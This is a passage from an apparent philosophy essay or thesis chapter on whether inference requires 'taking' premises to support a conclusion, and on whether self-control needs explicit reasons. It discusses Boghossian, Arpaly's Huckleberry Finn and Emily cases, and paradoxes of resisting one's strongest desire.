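- (Z) So, intention: I shall refuse this cigarette.

Under the taking condition, she must have A and B and also take them to support refusing. If C, the claim that A and B support refusing, is another premise, she must take A, B and C together to support refusing. If that claim, D, is also a premise, she needs a further premise, E. The regress continues without end, so she never reaches Z.

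Almost everyone agrees that whatever carries Sue from her premises to her conclusion cannot always be another premise. Defenders of the condition can accept this and say that taking plays some other part. They then have to explain how Sue comes to take A and B to support refusing, and how taking them this way leads her to refuse. Boghossian calls these two problems the ingress regress and the egress regress.

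The ingress regress begins when one asks why Sue takes *these* premises to support *this* conclusion. She may accept a general principle about ends and means, but she would have to apply it to the cigarette, and if applying it is an inference, that inference needs a taking of its own. Boghossian's later answer is that people can come to take premises to support a conclusion through an intuition. It just strikes Sue that refusing follows, much as it strikes people that there must be more whole numbers than even ones, even after they learn that there aren't. She doesn't have to justify an intuition by further reasoning, so the regress stops.

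Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, agrees that inference requires taking but thinks that an intuition is the wrong kind of state. He describes Tom, who believes that a demon marks certain people with spots and that they die soon afterwards. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease. It seems to Tom that they support his conclusion, and they do, but his conclusion is still unjustified because his grounds for connecting the two are absurd. Valaris infers that a taking, like a belief, must be open to criticism as unjustified. If he is right, the ingress regress starts again unless the taking is not a separate step, and he goes on to argue that it is not.

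### The tennis player

Boghossian responds to the egress regress with an example from tennis. A player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls his strokes, and he doesn't have to infer anything from it. A state of taking might control the drawing of a conclusion in the same way.

Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player does infer. He intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, he believes that it is coming to his left, and so he forms the intention to hit a backhand now. Without that belief, he wouldn't have formed that intention. Both states belong to him rather than to some mechanism inside him, and without the inference it is hard to explain why his stroke is rational. He has no time to go through the steps consciously, but Smithies denies that he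 needs to.

Sue may be in the tennis player's position. Suppose she resolved in January to refuse any cigarette she was offered. In the middle of her conversation, she sees the packet coming towards her and waves it away. If Boghossian is right about tennis, her resolution controls her hand without inference, which counts against the premise that an assessment can control action only through inference. If Smithies is right, she does infer, but she doesn't consciously take anything to support anything. A defender of the four-step argument can't use Boghossian's example to save the taking condition without weakening one of the other premises.

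A defender might answer that Sue made the inference in January, when she had time to think. That inference, like the student's resolution to get up early, would meet only the weaker demand that she consciously considered her reasons at some earlier time.

### Is the condition worth its price?

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that the condition creates problems and that the arguments for it don't justify accepting them. They don't claim that the regresses are decisive.

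One difficulty is that reasoners must have a concept of support. Suppose a child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree. She thinks he wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be somewhere else. The child seems to be reasoning, but it is less clear that she can think about one claim supporting another. Smithies gives the examples of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that picks up a ball because it knows who has come home. He thinks it implausible to deny that they know who is at the door, and hard to see how they could know this without inferring it.

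McHugh and Way then go through the condition's benefits. It was supposed to distinguish inference from mere causation, as in the case of the depressive. But Boghossian concedes that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", so the condition still needs an account of the right way. McHugh and Way reply that such an account will probably deal with the depressive by itself. A case from Smithies supports them. Suppose the depressive takes his fun to show that the world is full of suffering, and this causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. That isn't an inference, and if the same kind of association had produced his belief about suffering, that wouldn't have been one either, even though he would have taken his premise to support the belief and held it because of that. Similarly, Sue's cigarette could fall down the drain, this time because *taking* her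 lungs to be a reason to refuse it made her hand shake.

Another argument for the condition is that it explains why some inferences seem impossible. Nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic without working through a proof. Boghossian explains this by saying that nobody could directly take the axioms to support the theorem. McHugh and Way ask why nobody could. If the answer is that there is a limit to how irrational people can be, that limit would also explain why they can't make the inference, without appealing to taking.

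The argument from agency leads to a regress of its own. Suppose that inferring is an action, and that doing something for an aim always means reasoning from the aim and a belief about how to achieve it. Practical reasoning seems to be as much an action as any other reasoning. So before Sue could reason about the cigarette, she would have to reason about how to reason about it, and before that she would have to reason about how to do that, and so on. McHugh and Way accept that people infer with an aim, but deny that this requires a belief about what serves the aim.

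Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes a different test for theories of inference. G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", and Hlobil finds a counterpart in inference. Sue might say, "Smoking this would harm my lungs, so I shall refuse it, but the harm to my lungs is no reason to refuse." If inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion, she is contradicting herself, which would explain the oddity. McHugh and Way call her state inferential akrasia and explain it more simply. She is going badly wrong by her own lights, which is irrational whether or not she also has contradictory beliefs. They note that it is just as odd to believe that it is raining while believing that there is no reason to think so. But believing something cannot always require believing that there is a reason to believe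 it, because then having one belief would require having infinitely many.

Smithies accepts that we hold people responsible for reasoning badly but don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for anything. He explains the difference by the capacity to reflect on one's reasons, which toddlers and dogs lack. A toddler can still act for a reason, though. She can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, without representing her liking it as a reason to choose it. If people can choose ice cream for a reason in this way, anyone who thinks self-control requires explicit reasons has to explain why they couldn't also refuse it in this way.

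### What the defenders reply

Boghossian denies that taking must be a conscious episode, though critics often assume it must. He distinguishes several grades of inference. In the highest, a person considers a premise, asks herself what else it gives her reason to believe, sees that something follows, and accepts it for that reason. In quicker inferences, like the one about the wet streets, the conclusion seems to come at once, but Boghossian says that the taking is still there, tacitly. He compares this to learning to use an iPhone. People follow explicit instructions at first, and later unlock the phone while thinking about other things. They still grasp the instructions, since they try to recall them when something goes wrong.

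He says much the same about children. They need only a simple concept of support, which he conjectures comes with the distinction between appearance and reality, at around three or four. He notes that children say "so what?" early enough, but admits that he doesn't know the research. He accepts the consequence that non-human animals and machines don't infer in his sense, though he allows that transitions sensitive to the content of their states may account for what people call inference in them. This concession weakens the four-step argument, which depends on the claim that an assessment can control action only through inference *in Boghossian's sense*. His reasons for isolating that sense concern knowledge and responsibility, not control.

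The iPhone comparison fits some cases of self-control very well. An ex-smoker may spend months reminding herself why she quit, and then find that she turns cigarettes down without a thought. The comparison fits the toddler at the door less well, because the toddler never had any explicit instructions. Smithies also asks what sort of state a tacit taking is. It has to belong to the person and it isn't a conscious experience, so presumably it is a standing belief. He grants that reflective adults usually have such beliefs but doubts that the beliefs always guide the inference, since sometimes a person believes that her premises support her conclusion only because she finds herself disposed to draw it. Boghossian's two replies are also hard to combine, though each is reasonable. He stopped the ingress regress by appealing to intuitions, which can justify without needing justification because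 they are conscious experiences of how things seem. A mere disposition to have such an experience can't justify in that way.

Valaris avoids the regresses in another way. He holds that taking the premises to support a conclusion is part of inferring it. On his view, to believe that a conclusion follows from some premises is to rule out every possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. For example, Alma believes that the roses are red. When she considers whether they are coloured, she sees that they could not be red without being coloured. Since she has already ruled out their not being red, she has now ruled out their not being coloured. In her situation, seeing that the conclusion follows is coming to believe it, so she doesn't draw the conclusion in a separate step.

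Marcus suggests something similar for action. When a person acts for a reason, her acting for that reason consists in her seeing the action as the thing to do in light of it. This judgement isn't a separate event that sets off the action. Marcus doesn't require her to deliberate first, and thinks people usually don't. But he finds it highly implausible that a creature that could never explicitly ask what to do could make such judgements.

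These proposals work better for belief than for self-control. Someone who believes that the roses are red, and sees that red things must be coloured, can hardly doubt that the roses are coloured. But Frog says that they should stop eating cookies and then goes on eating them. If seeing an action as the thing to do amounted to doing it, he would have stopped. Marcus acknowledges that akrasia is a challenge for his view. People facing temptation need self-control because they can take a reason to support an action and still fail to act accordingly, so a solution that works for belief may not rule out this failure.

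Other philosophers have given up the condition altogether. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes below the level of the person could never satisfy it, so he rejects it. Shea, writing on the metacognition of inference, describes what they would be giving up, which is the person's having some appreciation that her conclusion follows. This appreciation helps to justify the conclusion, and it distinguishes inferring the conclusion from just finding it in her mind. The difficulty, as Shea says, is to allow for this appreciation without requiring an explicit belief about her beliefs.

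### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) draw on psychology to ask how inference differs from association. They begin with a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't notice the door of her flat opening. A moment later, she finds that she believes her roommate is home. The roommate is hardly ever there, and the person coming in is usually the landlord, but he is abroad. Association would presumably have made her think of the landlord, so it seems more plausible that she unconsciously used what she knew about his trip.

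They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition, a step between two thoughts with sentence-like structure that the thinker makes because that structure fits a logical rule built into her mental system. A rule is built in if, breakdowns aside, the system produces a thought that fits the rule's output whenever it has thoughts that fit the rule's input. For example, thoughts of the forms "if p then q" and "p" will lead it to "q". Neither the thinker nor any part of her has to represent the rule. Since the rule isn't a premise, the account avoids the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise, where each rule must be written down as a further premise before the conclusion can be drawn.

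Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If Sue learns that she was wrong about a premise, she will normally stop drawing the conclusion. Learning that doesn't break an association, which she can only undo by repeatedly experiencing the two associated things apart. So if Sue's trained response of picturing cancerous lungs would persist after she learned that cigarettes could no longer harm her, it probably works by association.

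Some experimental evidence supports unconscious inference of this kind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" appeared for 50 milliseconds, with masks before and after it, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made "q" easier to process. When the masked item was "q" instead, "p" did not become easier to process, although an association between the two would be expected to work in both directions. But the participants saw the conditional consciously, and processing "q" more easily is not the same as coming to believe it. The study is evidence for a simple, partly unconscious logical step, but it didn't test whether anyone can reason unconsciously to a decision against a strong desire.

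Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a bare inferential transition is enough for *implicit* taking, because the rule guides the thinker and her thoughts don't merely happen to fit it. *Explicit* taking, they say, requires her to be disposed to endorse the step by thinking something of the form "this, therefore that". They illustrate the difference with a logician who has come to believe that inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p" is invalid. She still makes the inference, but she isn't disposed to endorse it. Neither kind of taking has to be conscious.

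Implicit taking would satisfy the premise that inferring requires taking, but it doesn't support the premise that taking requires explicit reasons. McHugh and Way use "taking" to mean representing one thing as supporting another, which a built-in rule doesn't involve. They would say that the thinker only *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion. Whether to call this taking is partly a matter of words, but the four-step argument equivocates if "taking" is implicit in the premise that every inference involves taking and something richer in the premise that taking requires explicit, conscious reasons.

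The account has its own limits in explaining self-control. It covers only thoughts with sentence-like structure, so it doesn't explain how Sue gets from picturing herself gasping on the stairs to pushing the packet away. More seriously, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that beliefs and desires can't block a built-in rule. They contrast such rules with practical reasoning, in which a person who wants something and believes that an action will bring it about may still not act, because she also wants something incompatible. Temptation is such a case. Built-in rules may therefore explain how Sue unconsciously arrives at the belief that smoking would defeat her plans, but they don't yet explain how she gets from that belief to refusing the cigarette while she craves it.

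### What can be kept

McHugh and Way distinguish three weaker conditions that one might put in place of the taking condition. Applied to Sue, who infers from the harm to her lungs that she should refuse, they say the following:

| Condition | What it requires of Sue |
|---|---|
| Consequence | She takes the harm to support refusing, though perhaps only as a result of her inference. |
| Negative | She does not take the harm *not* to support refusing. |
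| Commitment | She is committed to the harm's supporting refusal, whether or not she has ever thought about it. |

The Consequence Condition still requires a concept of support, so it excludes the toddler and the dog. The Negative Condition includes them because they have no view about support, but it is false if the radical logician, who rejects a step and makes it anyway, is really inferring. McHugh and Way leave open whether such a person is possible. They accept only that she would be irrational, which is enough for the Commitment Condition.

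So the premise that inferring requires taking can be kept if it is read as a claim about commitment. If Sue refuses because of her lungs, she is irrational if she also denies that her lungs are a reason to refuse, or considers the question and suspends judgement. This requirement is weak. She can meet it even if no thought about support helped to cause her refusal, and even if she never had such a thought. McHugh and Way point out that people are committed in the same sense to everything they do being at least permissible.

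The premise that taking requires explicit and conscious reasons is even weaker. None of the philosophers considered here defends it if it means that the agent must have her reasons in mind when she acts. McDowell requires only that she be able to step back, Marcus doesn't require prior deliberation, and Boghossian lets the taking be tacit. It is more plausible that the reasons must be *accessible*, and Smithies accepts a version of this requirement even though he rejects the taking condition. He describes someone who goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that the friend will. She inferred it in her sleep, but from things she knows and can bring to mind when she asks herself how she knows. Smithies suggests that a state may belong to the person, rather than just to some system inside her, only if its content is accessible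 in this way.

His version concerns the facts from which a person reasons and doesn't require her to represent them as reasons, so it doesn't support the demand that reasons be explicit. It is also disputable, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count transitions as inferences without asking whether the thinker could become conscious of them. Explicit reasons are still necessary for what Smithies, following Tyler Burge, calls critical reasoning, in which people state their reasons and consider whether they are good. They may also be necessary for responsibility, if responsibility depends on a capacity for such reflection.

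On Smithies's version, Sue can be thinking only about the conversation and still infer that she should refuse the cigarette, as long as she could call the harm to mind.

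## Acting for reasons one has not stated

The four-step argument assumes that an assessment of reasons can control action only through an inference from them. If so, a person who acts for good reasons must at least have concluded in favour of what she does. Nomy Arpaly's "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000) describes someone who seems to act for good reasons after reaching the opposite conclusion.

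### Emily leaves chemistry

*acting rationally* (2019), a blog post on Arpaly's paper, retells the story of Emily, who is taking a PhD in chemistry. She is restless and unmotivated, but whenever she thinks it over she concludes that she should carry on. Her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't fit her research interests. These facts are making her unhappy, but she never considers them when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse, and she may well call this irrational. A few years later, settled in another job, she can explain what was wrong.

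Arpaly thinks that Emily was more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying, though still not fully rational. Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in another blog post, *Rational Akrasia* (2009), says that following her best judgement can make an agent significantly irrational, while acting against it makes her "only trivially so". Arpaly isn't advising anyone to act against their judgement. If Emily had decided that she should ignore her judgement and quit, she would have had a new judgement, in favour of quitting.

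An obvious objection is that Emily was lucky. There were good reasons to quit, but she couldn't have told anyone what they were, so it seems a coincidence that she did what they supported. Arpaly replies that people often act rationally without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about her fastest strokes, yet we call them brilliant. Arpaly also describes a second version of the story, in which Emily takes in the same facts over three years without deliberating about them, after which it dawns on her that she should quit. Arpaly calls this dawning.

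Neither example quite establishes what Arpaly needs. As Smithies argued about Boghossian's tennis player, someone with no time to deliberate may still infer. And when it dawns on Emily that she should quit, her judgement changes before she leaves, so she isn't acting against it. In the original story, it matters why she was unhappy. If she would have been content in a programme that suited her, her unhappiness was a response to her reasons for leaving, but if a wet winter would have made her just as miserable in any programme, it was only by luck that she did what she had reason to do.

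Coates describes a similar case. Alex is a nursing student whose grades are slipping because he has lost interest. He spends more and more time repairing motorcycles at a friend's shop, and he is good at it. He still believes he ought to finish his course, because nursing is respectable and people should finish what they start. One day he quits the course to work at the shop. He feels relieved, but thinks he is making a mistake.

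Coates thinks Alex's intention is rational because Alex is right about the facts that support it, namely his talents and interests. He contrasts Alex with a woman whose friend has been bitten by a snake. She has two vials, one of antidote and one of toxin, but mistakes each for the other. It would be irrational of her to give her friend the antidote, even though there is every reason to do so. On this view, a person can respond rationally to her reasons even if she is wrong about what they add up to, but not if she is wrong about the facts themselves. Emily is a harder case than Alex, because it isn't clear how much she knows about her own talents when she leaves.

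Brunero (2013), in *Rational Akrasia*, argues that Robert Audi and others fail to show that akrasia can be rational. But Coates agrees that believing one should do one thing while intending another is always irrational in some way, and claims only that the fault may lie in the belief. If he is right about Alex, reasons can shape an intention even when the agent has not judged that he should act on it. Alex may still have reasoned from "I'm good at this and I like it" to quitting without noticing, while his explicit judgment about what he should do stayed the same.

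### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known case of this kind comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy escaping an abusive home, travels down the river on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He resolves to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters, he can't get the words out. He tells them the man on the raft is white, then keeps them away by pretending the man is his father and has smallpox. He blames himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

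Jonathan Bennett, who brought the episode into philosophy in 1974, thought that Huck's sympathy had defeated his morality. In *Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, he treats sympathy as a feeling for someone in a plight, not a judgement about what one ought to do. Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that Huck acts for a moral reason, even though the belief that he is doing right isn't "anywhere in his head". Huck has spent weeks with Jim, who shares his language, his ignorance and his superstitions, and has even found himself apologising to him. Without ever thinking it through, he has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, and this is largely why he can't betray him. If he were moved instead by something like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes, Arpaly says, he wouldn't be acting for a reason and would deserve no praise.

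Arpaly calls doing the right thing against one's best judgement inverse akrasia. She doesn't think it always deserves credit, but she claims it does when the agent acts for the reasons that make the action right. Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, describe this as the difference between representing an action as right and being sensitive to what makes it right. Their example is a parent who thinks it morally right to be cold and distant with their child but can't help being attentive. The parent is sensitive to the child's needs but believes this is a weakness. Borchert and Dewey warn that if praise requires conscious representation or deliberation, neither this parent nor Huckleberry Finn qualifies for it. They admit they have little to say to readers who don't already find Huck's case convincing.

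In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck acts against his judgement. Twain expanded the episode to read aloud on a world tour that he began in 1895. In the expanded version, Huck says as he paddles away that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that by the time Huck meets the slave hunters, he is confused, feels a moral pull in both directions, and has no judgement about what is best.

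Holton calls it "moral blindsight" when a person acts for a moral reason while quite unaware of doing so. He doesn't rule it out, but he expects it to be rare. People like to think well of themselves, so a person moved by a good reason has an incentive to notice it, and Holton wants an explanation when she doesn't.

Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on whether she reads Twain correctly. She is right in one respect, because a single possible case is enough to refute a claim about what acting for a reason *requires*. Holton questions how we judge such a case. Readers admire the Huck they have come to know over many pages, and they might not feel the same about a Huck with no inkling that he was doing right. Emily and Alex may be better examples, since it is easy to explain why they overlook their reasons. Someone who has put years into a course and believes in finishing what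 she starts may not want to look closely at why she is unhappy.

### The regress of deliberation

In 2012, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder published a more general argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about particular people. Suppose that nobody can act for a reason without deliberating first. If Sue refuses a cigarette for a reason, she must have deliberated about whether to refuse it. But deliberating is also something people do voluntarily and for reasons. Sue might have deliberated because she was unsure what to do. On the same supposition, she must first have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about *that*, and so on without end, so she could never have started.

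Arpaly and Schroeder think that a regress also follows from the view that Sue acted for a reason because she could have deliberated and reached the same decision. That possible deliberation would itself have been done for reasons, which on this view would depend on a further deliberation she could have carried out, and so on. Each step adds another action, unlike in Carroll's regress, where each step adds a premise. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary, and that such processes produce deliberation itself.

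The argument shows that deliberation can't precede everything people do for reasons. Whether the same is true of inference depends on what inference is. If inferring is an action, as Boghossian holds, it leads to a similar regress, which McHugh and Way describe. But if people can infer without doing so voluntarily, as the reader in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example seems to when she finds herself believing that her roommate is home, inference could be one of the processes that Arpaly and Schroeder have in mind. The claim that assessments control action only through inference would then survive, though in a weaker form than the four-step argument requires.

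The argument also leaves open which actions people can perform for reasons without deliberating. Someone could accept it and still hold that resisting a strong craving always takes deliberation, and that the things people do without deliberating are simpler, such as turning their attention to a question.

Peter Railton's work on what he calls fluent agency makes this reply less plausible. Fluent agents respond to reasons skilfully without stopping to deliberate. For example, when Sue talks to her friend, she slows down if he looks puzzled, drops a subject that upsets him, and waits for him to finish a story. She has reasons for all this, but she couldn't keep the conversation going if she deliberated about each one. Deliberation takes a similar skill. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has to notice which considerations matter and when she has thought enough, and she can't settle all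 of this by deliberating further.

So unreflective responses to reasons can be quite sophisticated, but fluency doesn't guarantee that a person is responding well. A habitual smoker can light a cigarette as fluently as Sue talks, while thinking it would be better not to. Fluent people can also often stop and think when something goes wrong, so Railton's view is compatible with requiring that a person be able to bring her reasons to mind.

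### Does Huck control himself?

Even if Arpaly is right that Huck protects Jim for a good reason, Huck doesn't seem to exercise self-control in doing so. He has judged that he should turn Jim in and resolved to do it. In the terms used here, his friendship with Jim is the temptation, and he gives in to it. If he had forced himself to tell the truth, he would have shown self-control in a terrible cause. Even if Holton is right that Huck no longer has a judgement about what is best, Huck still fails to do what he intended. Holton himself thinks Huck is plausibly weak-willed, perhaps twice over, because he had earlier promised Jim not to tell and then resolved to break that promise.

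*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) makes a case for reading Huck's conduct as a moral incapacity rather than inverse akrasia. If he can't bring himself to betray Jim, that might speak well of his character, but it would not be an exercise of self-control. Holton finds it easy to imagine Huck betraying Jim.

What Huck does next is a better candidate for self-control. Once he has said that the man is white, he means to protect Jim and has to keep up a story about smallpox. If his conscience is pressing him to confess and he keeps to the story anyway, he exercises self-control on Koi's conception, even if he still thinks he is doing wrong. It would be rational self-control if he kept lying for Jim's sake, but not if he did so only because he was afraid of being caught.

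Huck's refusal to betray Jim therefore shows at most that people act for reasons they don't recognise, not that self-control is possible without explicit reasons. To test that, we need a case in which a person resists temptation in order to do what she intends, without having her reasons explicitly in mind.

### A reliable resister and a lucky one

Ana and Ben used to gamble, and both have decided to stay out of betting shops. Every Friday they walk home past the same shop with their wages. Each feels drawn to it, remembers deciding not to go in, and crosses the road. Neither thinks about why, and if someone asked, each would say only, "I don't go in there any more."

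Ana crosses because years of losing the rent have taught her to keep away when her money is at risk. She also leaves the room when her friends start playing cards for money, but she'll happily play for matchsticks. Ben crosses because the shop is painted the same green as a hospital ward where he once spent a miserable month, and the colour makes him queasy. If the owners repainted the shop, he would go in despite his decision.

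Reliability is not what makes Ana's self-control rational. If every betting shop in the country were painted that green and always would be, Ben would stay out of them just as reliably as she does. Arpaly makes a similar point about Immanuel Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Even if an invisible hand made the profit motive reliably produce right actions, she says, it would still seem accidental that the grocer acted well, because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right.

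Ana and Ben differ in what would change their behaviour. If the betting shop became a bakery but kept its green paint, Ana would walk past it without a thought and Ben would still cross the road. If a friend set up a card game for money in a white room, Ana would leave and Ben would sit down. Ana is responding to the risk of losing money she needs, which is a good reason not to gamble, while Ben is responding to the colour of the paint.

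Someone might object that Ana is lucky too, because she doesn't grasp why she is doing the right thing. Zoë Johnson King argues against Arpaly in a similar way. As Holton reports her principle, a person does a certain kind of thing accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing that kind of thing. By this principle, if Huck has no idea that he is doing right, he does right by accident and deserves no moral credit.

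Holton rejects the principle, using cycling as a counterexample. To turn left without skidding, a cyclist has to lean left, and the normal way to do this is to turn the handlebars briefly to the right. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, yet they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to, so it isn't an accident. Holton doesn't think Huck is like the cyclist, since Huck notices both that he plans to turn Jim in and that he fails to. But the example still shows that someone can do something unknowingly without doing it by luck.

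Doing right by accident is different from controlling oneself by accident. Arpaly describes an extremist called Ron who badly wants to kill Tamara, but refrains because he thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew. He sees nothing generally wrong with killing people. Arpaly says it is an accident that Ron does the right thing, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. But he does not control himself by accident, because he stops for an explicit, conscious reason. A person can therefore have an explicit reason for what she does and still do *right* only by luck. Luck matters to self-control only when a person's conduct matches her intention by accident, and it is no accident that Ana's conduct matches hers.

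### Whose standpoint wins, and who can correct it

Another objection is that a person hasn't controlled herself when an unexamined feeling determines what she does. Korsgaard would say that Huck hasn't endorsed what moves him. Arpaly and Schroeder, by contrast, think his action reveals something important about who he is. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, cases like his are often used to support the view that people are responsible for conduct that reveals their real values, including values they have never endorsed or noticed. But the paper argues that philosophers who assess people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves.

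Even if Huck's feeling for Jim belongs to his real self, acting on it need not be self-control. Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, describes a man who values his family slightly more when he is at home and his career slightly more when he is at work. One morning he thinks that he, as a whole person, has most reason to leave for work at nine, but that the part of him currently in control has most reason to leave at ten. Sebo argues that it can be rational for him to stay until ten. Staying comes from a standpoint of his own, but Sebo still counts it as akratic because it goes against the man's more comprehensive judgement. This objection has much less force against Ana. She has decided not to gamble, so when she crosses the road, she accepts the motive she acts on.

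The objection that unreflective people can't correct themselves is harder to answer. Holton, following Gilbert Ryle, notes that experienced cyclists often struggle at first on a tricycle. They turn the handlebars as they would on a bicycle, and the tricycle goes the wrong way. Ana could run into similar trouble. Suppose a colleague shows her an app for making risky trades in foreign currency. It doesn't look like gambling, so she may lose a month's wages before she becomes wary of it. If she had thought "I shouldn't risk money I need", she could have seen straight away that this applied to the app. Explicit reasons can help people respond well to new situations.

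But people don't always need explicit reasons to correct themselves. In Arpaly's second story, Emily gradually comes to see that she should quit without deliberating about it, although it takes her three years. Ana might likewise become wary of the app after a few losses. Explicit reasoning also doesn't always help. Huck tries to reason his way to an excuse for not turning Jim in and fails, because it never occurs to him to question what everyone around him believes about slavery. His explicit reasoning needs correcting, and his experience of Jim gives him a way to correct it.

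## How a temptation is overcome while it is strongest

On most Fridays Ana crosses the road without much trouble. But if one Friday she wants to go into the betting shop more than she wants anything else, it is hard to see how she could keep herself out. Philosophers mostly discuss this problem using food. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, describes Sally, a dieter who is out to dinner with friends when the dessert cart arrives. She now wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else.

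### Impossible or superfluous

Suppose Sally's desire to eat the pie has a strength of 8 and her desire to refrain has a strength of 6, both invented numbers. Sripada starts from a principle that is part of common sense and that many philosophers accept. A person who most desires to do something, and believes she is free to do it, will do it if she does anything intentionally. By this principle, Sally will eat the pie because her desire to eat it is stronger.

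Making an effort to resist is also something she does, so it too needs a desire behind it. She wants to resist only as a way of refraining, so that desire should have a strength of 6. Not resisting is a way of getting the pie, so the desire not to resist should have a strength of 8. The desire to resist is then the weaker one, just as the desire to refrain was. If the desire to resist had a strength of 9, eating the pie would no longer be what she most wants. And if her desire to refrain had a strength of 8 and her desire to eat a strength of 6, she would have nothing to overcome. Watzl's *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers* describes the paradox as a dilemma in which resisting a temptation while it is active seems either impossible or superfluous.

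One quick solution is to define what people prefer as whatever they choose, as some economists do. On this definition, if Sally leaves the pie, she preferred to leave it and so never resisted her strongest desire. Watzl objects that preferences are supposed to explain behaviour, but preferences defined this way only summarise it.

In this debate, the strength of a desire is its power to produce action, not how intense it feels. Sally's craving could feel overwhelming and still have less of this power than a mild wish to stick to her diet. Many everyday stories of resistance may be like this. If so, they aren't puzzling, and they don't show whether anyone ever resists a desire that really is the strongest.

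The paradox matters for rational self-control because, if the strongest desire always wins, Sally's reasons for dieting can help her only by changing how strong her desires are. The proposed solutions either explain how reasons do this or deny that the strongest desire always wins.

### Changing what one most wants

Smith and Kennett (1997), in *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional*, keep the principle and deny that resisting is an action. According to Haas's *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, their view depends on a distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Suppose Sally wants health for its own sake with a strength of 10 and immediate pleasure with a strength of 8. If she were fully rational about means and ends, her desire to refrain would also have a strength of 10, and she would leave the pie. But the pie is vivid and her future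 health is not, so her desire to refrain has a strength of only 6. Then she finds herself thinking of the pie as a lump of fat. This raises her desire to refrain to 10, and eating is no longer what she most wants.

Sally didn't need a desire to have this thought, because she didn't bring it about intentionally. The thought came from a reliable disposition to have such thoughts at such times, which she may have by nature or from training. This is the kind of tendency towards coherence that Smith finds in Jean, who puts down his chocolate. Shame, or the thought that one is being stupid, can work the same way. Sally's judgement that she should refrain may trigger the tendency, but she doesn't have to go over her reasons.

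Sripada replies that resisting feels like something people do. They tell themselves to push the urge away, which would be odd if they couldn't. They can also usually feel the difference between daydreaming and working at something, such as adding two large numbers, and resisting feels like work. This isn't conclusive, because trying to remember a forgotten name also feels like work, although the name comes back by itself. Smith and Kennett could allow that Sally strains to resist and say that the thought that then occurs to her is what changes her desires. But straining is an action, so they would have to say what motivates it, and the paradox would return.

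Alfred Mele replied in 1997 that Smith and Kennett underestimate what people can do at the moment of temptation. Smith and Kennett rejected his alternative, and Mele (1998) defended it and criticised theirs. In his main example, which Sripada quotes, Ian is watching golf on television although he judges that he ought to get back to work. He decides to stop at the next commercial break, but the break passes and he is still watching. Finally he says to himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!" He then turns off the set and goes back to work.

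Suppose Ian's desire to watch golf has a strength of 8 and his desire to paint the shed has a strength of 6. He can't do both at once, but he can order himself to paint while he is still watching, so giving the order competes only with keeping quiet. If his desire to keep quiet took on the full strength of his desire to watch, he would keep quiet. But Mele thinks desires do not always pass on their full strength to the means of satisfying them. Ian's attention is on the golf, not on the advantages of keeping quiet, so his desire to keep quiet perhaps has a strength of only 2. When the order occurs to him, he is picturing his wife's surprise at a freshly painted shed, which might give his desire to utter it a strength of 5, so he utters it. Painting then becomes what he most wants to do, either because he is in the habit of obeying himself or because the order turns his mind to the shed.

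Ian has an explicit judgement about what to do and a conscious thought in favour of painting. But the order contains no reason, and the thought of his wife helps because it is vivid, whether or not it is a weighty consideration. Sripada finds it odd that a narrow focus on what is attractive kept Ian on the sofa and a narrow focus on something else now gets him off it, since people usually think of willpower as taking *more* into account. That is a fair objection to the explanation of Ian's case, but it doesn't count against the idea that a desire for an end can pass on too little of its strength to the desire for the means. Smith and Kennett need that idea too, since they think this is initially true of Sally's desire for health.

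Watzl also thinks that a further action is open to the agent, namely shifting her attention. Christina has resolved to go for a run after work and then eat a salad, but on the way home she stops at the window of a pastry shop. She prefers eating a cookie to going for the run. Watzl's argument that she can still control herself has four steps:

1. A preference leads to intentional action only through attention. To eat the cookie, Christina has to attend to it and to what is good about it.
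2. She can prefer eating the cookie and, at the same time, prefer that it take up less of her attention.
3. If she acts on her preference about attention, she can intentionally break the link between wanting the cookie and eating it.
4. If she does so, she intentionally exercises self-control.

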